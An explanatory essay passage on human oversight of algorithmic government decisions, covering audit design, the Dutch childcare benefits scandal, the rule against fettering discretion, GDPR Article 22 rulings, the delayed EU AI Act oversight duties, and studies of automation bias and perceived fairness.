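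Audits usually concentrate on exceptions that officials granted, since those cost money or cause scandals. Suppose an agency grants 100 requests and refuses 900, and 10% of each are wrong. An audit of the grants alone would find 10 mistakes and miss 90. Auditors should sample both and, as in a noise audit, have a second official decide each sampled case without knowing the first decision. They should also compare results across groups of applicants, in case the officials share a prejudice.

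Even a careful audit of the files will favour people who are good at explaining themselves. One applicant may write that she paid late because she was in hospital, while another in the same position writes only that she is sorry. Dutch parents found it especially hard to explain themselves because they could complain only through a call centre, where officials seem to have had instructions since 2013 not to help them. The Venice Commission recommended simple, informal procedures and neutral help with making complaints. A later parliamentary inquiry called for wider access to legal aid and more human contact, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

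Officials could also ask every applicant the same plain questions, such as whether illness, bereavement or a mistake by the agency caused the problem. Better still, the agency can look for people who have not asked for help. At the end of September 2026, the Dutch lower house approved a bill that would let councils use personal data to tell residents about support they may be entitled to (Enneking, 2026, *Kamer stemt in met Wet proactieve dienstverlening*). This would help people who make their case badly or not at all, but it relies on the kind of data-sharing that can also be used to hunt for errors.

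### What the law requires

In English law and systems descended from it, an authority with discretion may adopt a policy but may not apply it so rigidly that it stops considering individual cases, which is called fettering its discretion. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The government refused the company an investment grant because government policy excluded items that cost less than £25. The House of Lords allowed the policy, on condition that officials remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

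A program can break this rule if officials treat its output as final. McCann distinguishes tasks by how much discretion the law leaves. Vancouver can safely automate its dog licences, because anyone who provides the information and pays the fee gets one. Deciding whether a dog has a known tendency to attack without provocation requires judgement, which has to come from the people and procedures around the algorithm. But the rule protects discretion only where the law grants some, and in the Dutch case officials thought they had none.

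Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the more specific right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

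Courts have made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the program recommends. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a customer who had been refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. It held that a complex formula would not meet this requirement, and suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

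It is less clear how Article 22 would apply to a system like the Dutch risk model, which chose people for a manual check. After the SCHUFA ruling, much would depend on how strongly officials relied on the selection when deciding to stop a payment.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that build high-risk systems and organisations that use them. High-risk uses include deciding on public benefits, marking exams and helping judges apply the law. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. The Act also requires organisations using a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

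These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for such systems in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. Cooley reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for the duties as 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into products have until 2 August 2028. The EU wanted technical standards and guidelines to be ready first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Until the duties apply, people in the EU must rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

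### Whether people defer to machines

Human oversight helps only if people can tell when the machine is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

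Officials do not always defer to algorithms, however, and Virginia's judges often ignored the state's risk scores. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) report three experiments in the Netherlands, which found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. Civil servants who took part shortly after the childcare scandal did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but that alertness may fade.

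Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it can make a flawed system seem acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they adopt a system. This is a better test than whether a human signed the decision.

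An agency could test whether officials catch the system's mistakes by occasionally giving them recommendations it knows to be wrong, and correcting the results before they affect anyone. The override rate alone is less informative, because a low rate may mean that the system makes few mistakes. But if an audit finds that the system is wrong in 2% of cases and officials override it in 0.1%, they are catching at most one mistake in 20.

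### How people see automated decisions

People's objections to automated decisions depend on the task. In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee asked people about decisions made by either a manager or an algorithm. They thought the two were about equally fair at assigning and scheduling work, but that the algorithm was less fair at hiring and evaluating staff. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of American adults said it was unacceptable to use automated risk scores for people seeking parole. Both studies predate the wide use of language models, so opinions may have changed.

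Giving people a chance to be heard seems to make an AI judge's proceedings feel fairer. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, 2022) found that people thought proceedings before a human judge were fairer than the same proceedings before an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave decisions that were easier to understand. The gap seemed to come mainly from doubts that the AI would reach the right result and consider the case thoroughly.

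These ratings measure how fair a procedure seems, and an agency could raise them by holding hearings that never change a decision. The agency should also record how often hearings change decisions, and whether people without a lawyer succeed as often as people with one when the facts are similar.
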